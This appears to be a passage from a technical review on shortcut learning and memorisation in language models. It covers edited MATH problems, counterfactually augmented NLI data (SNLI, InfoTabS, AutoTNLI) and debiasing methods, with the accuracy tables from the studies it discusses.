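MetaMath's results illustrate memorisation. Of the 279 originals, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. After the edits that keep the method, MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on the test problems. Nearly all of its correct answers on the originals were to problems it had probably seen. Several other small models also did much better on originals from the training set. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 45.1% of those and 24.4% of the originals from the test set. But none of these models lost more than 10 points on the training problems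 after the same edits, compared with MetaMath's 25.

The large drops in the last column are harder to interpret because those problems are meant to be more difficult and there are no human scores for comparison. The wrong solutions are more informative. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the edited version, the three are picked in order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. The second person must therefore be in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

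Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models to problems that the model could solve in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying memorised methods where they no longer work. These percentages are rough estimates because each is based on 20 cases. They also found that including the original problem and its solution in the prompt could lower accuracy on the edited problem, since the model may copy the method and miss the change.

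This resembles the shortcuts in NLI, in that a familiar pattern triggers a familiar response. But a memorised method is valid mathematics applied to the wrong problem, while predicting contradiction whenever the word "sleeping" appears is never a valid way to do inference.

The project's website lists later runs of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. Models have since improved so much that the original problems are now a poor test. According to Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), the company no longer runs new models on a 500-problem version of the benchmark because scores have levelled off near the top. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.4% and GPT-5 scored 96.0%. These scores are for unedited problems, so they don't show whether the newer models still misapply old methods.

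Researchers still use small numerical edits to test whether models have memorised problems. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a program changes one number in problems that a model has already answered correctly without writing out any reasoning. A model that had memorised the problem may repeat the old answer. Selecting only problems the model got right will include some lucky guesses, so a modest drop in accuracy after the edit would be normal even without memorisation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) adds that changing a number also changes a problem's constraints, so the edited version may not be equally hard. Counting how often the model gives the original answer to the edited problem avoids both difficulties, since bad luck or a harder calculation would rarely produce that number.

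## Does training on edited examples improve generalisation?

Training a model on edited examples that expose a shortcut might also stop the model from relying on that shortcut. Such training usually raises accuracy on new edits of the same kind, but often lowers it on other kinds. There is little evidence in NLI that it prepares a model for new domains better than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

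### How an edit cancels a cue

When there are two labels, combining the original examples with label-flipping edits makes any cue that the editors leave unchanged equally common under both labels. If 88 of 100 hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions and the other 12 are entailments, flipping the labels by changing only the premises adds 12 contradictions and 88 entailments. The combined set has 100 of each, so a model trained on it learns nothing about the label from "sleeping".

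Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI collection extends this to three labels, since each original hypothesis appears once with every label. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, but only 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that included the revisions. It still beat chance, probably because each revised hypothesis appears with only one label and may contain new cues to it.

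Words that the editor leaves unchanged can't help a model tell the two versions apart, even if those words matter in other examples. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a premise about two children eating pizza. Changing "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking" turns an entailment into a contradiction. Because "two" occurs in both versions, a simple model trained on this pair would rely entirely on the verb and miss the contradiction in "The three children are eating".

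They analyse this with a linear model. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1, and let a feature *x* have an average value of *m* when the label is 1 and −*m* when it is −1. The average of *yx* on the original data is then *m*, which measures how well the feature predicts the label. After adding one edited copy of each example, with its label reversed, the average becomes

½(*m* − *m*) = 0 if the edits leave the feature alone

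½(*m* + *m*) = *m* if they move it to the value typical of the new label

A model trained on edited examples gives no weight to features that the edits leave unchanged, whether they are writers' habits or meaningful words. Joshi and He prove that if the edits change too few of the meaningful features, the model can have a larger error than one trained without edits.

### The dispute over the revised SNLI pairs

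Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on different parts of their collection. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 1,670 originals and all their revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

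Training on the full mixture instead of the same number of originals raised scores by 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 on revised hypotheses, but lowered them by 4.3 on ordinary pairs. On revised premises, the model trained on the mixture even outscored BERT trained on 500,000 originals by 10 points. Cues in the hypotheses can't explain that gain, because a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the same mixture scored 25.8% on revised premises, which is below chance. Cues that the workers added to the premises might explain some of it.

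Training on one kind of revision did not reliably help with the other. BERT scored 50.1% on revised hypotheses when trained only on revised premises, but 59.5% when trained on half as many original pairs (1,670).

Kaushik and colleagues tested models on new domains only for sentiment analysis. BERT trained on a mixture of original and revised film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of originals. The mixture also raised accuracy by about 4 points on tweets and on Yelp reviews.

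Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared edited examples with the same amount of ordinary NLI training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the 8,300-pair mixture of original and edited examples, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the roughly 1,700 originals alone. They trained 20 times on each dataset and tested on MultiNLI. Models trained on the mixture did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the ordinary pairs.

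Adding edited examples therefore helps compared with adding nothing, but not compared with adding the same number of new examples. Editing could still be the better choice if it cost less, but Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one. An edited example also repeats most of its original. The mixture of original and edited examples contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, while an ordinary sample of the same size contains 60,200.

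One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the meaning. Models trained on the mixture of original and revised examples did worse on this test than models trained on only the 1,700 originals, probably because the workers who wrote the revisions often inserted negations to create contradictions.

Kaushik and colleagues found large gains on new revisions by the same pool of workers, and Huang and colleagues found no advantage on text from other sources. These results don't conflict, because the two groups tested on different kinds of data.

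### The range of the edits

Joshi and He looked for the reason in the kinds of edit that workers make. They sorted the SNLI revisions by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, with 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs for comparison. Each figure is the average accuracy of five runs, in per cent:

| Trained on | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
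|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on examples with replaced words raised scores by 4.5 points on edits of that type, but scores on the other five types averaged 4.7 points lower than with ordinary training data. Training on insertions raised scores by 4.4 points on insertions and lowered them by 6.4 on the other types. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category that overlaps with several others, did about as well as ordinary data on the unseen types.

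Training on edited examples doesn't always do harm. On BoolQ, training with edits that replaced words improved accuracy on all five types tested. These edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the model still saw plenty of ordinary questions.

Joshi and He also kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types in it. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with each addition. But collecting more revisions from the same workers didn't have the same effect, apparently because the workers soon ran out of new kinds of edit. Revised data beat ordinary SNLI data on MultiNLI only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. Replacing ordinary pairs with the same number of revised ones raised BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered that of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

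The revisions also strengthened two familiar cues. Hypotheses with a negation were contradictions more often than in the original data, and hypotheses that repeated the premise's words were more often entailments. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on revised data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

Allowing freer edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to film reviews. Training on the edited reviews improved sentiment classification both in the original domain and outside it, and in some settings worked better than training on human-written minimal edits. The study did not include NLI.

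### Fine-tuning on the InfoTabS probes

The table experiments show a similar trade-off. Gupta and colleagues took the RoBERTa-large model already trained on InfoTabS and fine-tuned it further on 100 to 300 examples from their probes, either edited hypotheses or edited tables. Here is its accuracy, in per cent, before and after training on 100:

| Tested on | 100 edited hypotheses | 100 edited tables |
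|---|---|---|
| α1 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 74.9 → 69.7 |
| α2 | 65.6 → 62.2 | 65.6 → 63.9 |
| α3 | 64.9 → 58.5 | 64.9 → 59.7 |
| Same kind of edit, label kept | 69.6 → 65.7 | 69.7 → 75.0 |
| Same kind of edit, label flipped | 51.5 → 57.9 | 44.0 → 50.4 |

Training on edited tables raised accuracy by 6.4 points on label-flipping edits of the kind used in training, but lowered it on all three InfoTabS test sets. Using more edited tables didn't improve this trade-off. With 300, accuracy on flipped tables reached 52.1%, but accuracy on the α1 test set fell to 67.3%.

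Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model had been using artefacts in the original data that no longer worked after the extra training. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause. Nobody edited neutral hypotheses for the probes, so the extra training examples included none, and the model may have become less likely to answer "neutral". After training on 100 edited hypotheses, accuracy on the unedited entailments and contradictions fell by only 0.9 points. If those pairs are typical of α1, accuracy on its neutral hypotheses must have fallen by about 20 points to produce the overall drop of 7.4. Fewer "neutral" answers wouldn't explain the result for edited tables, where accuracy on the unedited entailments and contradictions fell by 5.9 points.

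### Several kinds of edit at once

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues tried five kinds of hypothesis edit, separately and together. They started from RoBERTa-large trained on InfoTabS and used 500 further examples of each kind. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Extra training | α1 | α2 | α3 | Typing errors | Negation | Number | Place | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
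| Typing errors | 75.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 64.6 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Number | 62.1 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Place | 55.8 | 58.7 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 |
| Paraphrase | 73.6 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 |
| All five, mixed | 72.6 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

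Training on examples with changed place names raised the score on that kind of edit by 16 points and lowered α1 by 17. It also improved the score on changed numbers almost as much as training on changed numbers did. The two edits test skills that have little in common, but in the paper's examples both turn an entailment into a contradiction. A model that learned to answer "contradiction" more often would do well on both edits and badly on ordinary hypotheses.

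Training on a mixture of all five kinds of edit avoided most of the loss of accuracy. It raised average accuracy on the edits by 8.5 points and hardly changed accuracy on α1 and α2, but it lowered accuracy on α3, the set with unseen domains, by 3 points. Training on the same five sets one after another worked much less well, because training on later sets partly undid what the model had learned from earlier ones. The average change ranged from −1.9 to 4.4 points, depending on the order.

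*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a similar pattern for MultiNLI at a much larger scale, with models trained on about 390,000 pairs and different numbers of edit types. Adding one type lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, while using six raised it to 62.3%. All the edit-based methods made predictions more stable on rewritten pairs without changing held-out accuracy, so neither measure would have revealed the loss on HANS from using one type.

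### AutoTNLI as extra training data

AutoTNLI offers far more data than any of these edited sets. Kumar and colleagues designed it so that true and false hypotheses come from similar templates, which makes the wording a weaker guide to the label. They trained the entailment-or-contradiction stage of their RoBERTa-base system on AutoTNLI before training it on InfoTabS. The accuracies of the whole two-stage system, in per cent, were:

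| Training before InfoTabS | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.72 | 59.11 | 56.94 |
| AutoTNLI, real tables only | 67.56 | 59.22 | 56.94 |
| AutoTNLI with counterfactual tables | 69.33 | 58.94 | 58.17 |
| MultiNLI, then AutoTNLI with counterfactual tables | 69.89 | 61.28 | 58.61 |

The version with counterfactual tables gained 1.6 points on α1 and 1.2 on α3, or 29 and 22 more correct answers out of 1,800. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The version also has six times as many tables, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than from the tables being counterfactual. Accuracy on α2, where counterfactual data ought to help most, did not rise until the researchers added MultiNLI. They did not test MultiNLI alone at this stage, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

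Results with less InfoTabS data suggest why α2 barely moved. These are the accuracies of the second stage, for which guessing gives 50%, without AutoTNLI and then with its real tables:

| Share of InfoTabS used | α1 | α2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 / 59.4 | 50.2 / 59.0 |
| 5% | 65.8 / 69.1 | 43.8 / 54.9 |
| 15% | 69.1 / 70.7 | 47.3 / 54.0 |
| 25% | 69.8 / 72.4 | 49.8 / 56.3 |
| All | 73.6 / 73.8 | 56.9 / 57.4 |

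Training on AutoTNLI first raised the α2 score by 11 points, from below chance to above it, when the model was then trained on 5% of InfoTabS, but by only half a point when it was trained on all of it. Any amount of further training on InfoTabS lowered the α2 score of a model trained on AutoTNLI. The same training raised its α1 score by up to 14 points, so the model was evidently learning the writers' cues again. AutoTNLI's templates can't cancel those cues because they don't contain the writers' phrasing. Cancelling them would require editing the InfoTabS hypotheses themselves.

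AutoTNLI is still useful for a team with few human-written examples. With only 5% of the InfoTabS training data, adding AutoTNLI raised second-stage accuracy on α3 from 57.7% to 63.5%. However, AutoTNLI covers festivals, which makes α3 less of an unseen-domain test.

### Training on contrast sets written by a model

Lin added the 3,000 hypotheses that Gemini 1.5 Pro had rewritten to SNLI's 550,000 training pairs and fine-tuned a small model, ELECTRA-small. He then had Gemini write a second set of 3,000. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

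| | SNLI test | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.0 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| SNLI and the first set | 89.1 | 90.6 | 87.9 |

The rise of 7.4 points on the first set is weak evidence of generalisation, because the model had trained on those examples with their labels. Lin had also made them from SNLI test pairs, so the second model's training data included some of the test premises. Its ordinary test score is therefore contaminated too.

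The second set gives better evidence. Extra training corrected 141 answers and made 52 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 89 that is too large to attribute to the choice of examples. Lin describes the second set as containing new kinds of edit, but Gemini wrote both sets and made the same six label changes. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on contradictions, 2.2 on neutral hypotheses and 1.2 on entailments. ELECTRA-small may have become better at comparing the sentences, or it may have learned how Gemini writes a contradiction. Training a hypothesis-only classifier on the first set and testing it on the second would help distinguish these explanations, but Lin did not report doing this.

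### Removing shortcuts without edited examples

Other methods keep the original data and change how the model learns from it. *UNMASK* compares several of them by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI and testing it on HANS. Product of experts trains the model together with a second one that relies on shortcuts, so the main model has less reason to learn them. Another method, called "just train twice", finds the examples that a first model gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second round. LEACE tries to erase the shortcut feature from the model's internal representation of the text. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent. The first three columns cover the examples where the correct answer is non-entailment:

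| | Same words | Unbroken run of words | Grammatical unit | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| Just train twice | 34.2 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 58.2 |
| Product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| LEACE | 50.2 | 35.8 | 34.3 | 57.3 |

The best method, a reweighted version of product of experts, reached 65.0% on all of HANS. Guessing gives 50%, so the improvements are real but modest. Product of experts also did much better when a hypothesis merely reused the premise's words than when it copied an unbroken run of them, though the two shortcuts are closely related. Its scores in the first column had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs. LEACE did relatively well on non-entailment, but its accuracy on true entailments fell to 72%.

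Users can also try to cancel a shortcut without retraining the model, by averaging its answers over versions of an input that differ only in the shortcut. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had some success with this in grading mathematics and classifying biographies, but they did not test it on NLI. The method also requires users to know the shortcut in advance.

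### What a clean test requires

Training a model on one kind of edit makes later tests with that kind of edit less informative, because the model can also learn the editors' habits. A model that has learned "a changed place means contradiction" will score well on new edits of that kind without checking the table, so high accuracy on them no longer shows whether a model is making inferences or applying that rule.

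A clean test therefore needs edits of a kind the model hasn't trained on, made by different people or a different language model. The original examples must also be new to the model, because if the training set contains an edited version of a table, other hypotheses about that table are no longer independent test examples. α2 meets these conditions reasonably well for a model trained on AutoTNLI, whose hypotheses come from templates.

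Knowledge of the test can influence the method as well as the data. One comparison method in *Peel, Don't Whack* uses a biased model whose designers chose its features with HANS in mind. The method's HANS score can show that it removes a known shortcut, but not that it would find others.

Researchers should compare a model whose training set includes edited examples with one trained on the same number of examples, all unedited, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Otherwise, any benefit of having more data will look like a benefit of editing. They should retrain the hypothesis-only classifier on the enlarged training set, since a classifier trained on the original data can't detect cues that the editors introduced. When testing on new domains, they must also keep the test topics out of the edited training data.
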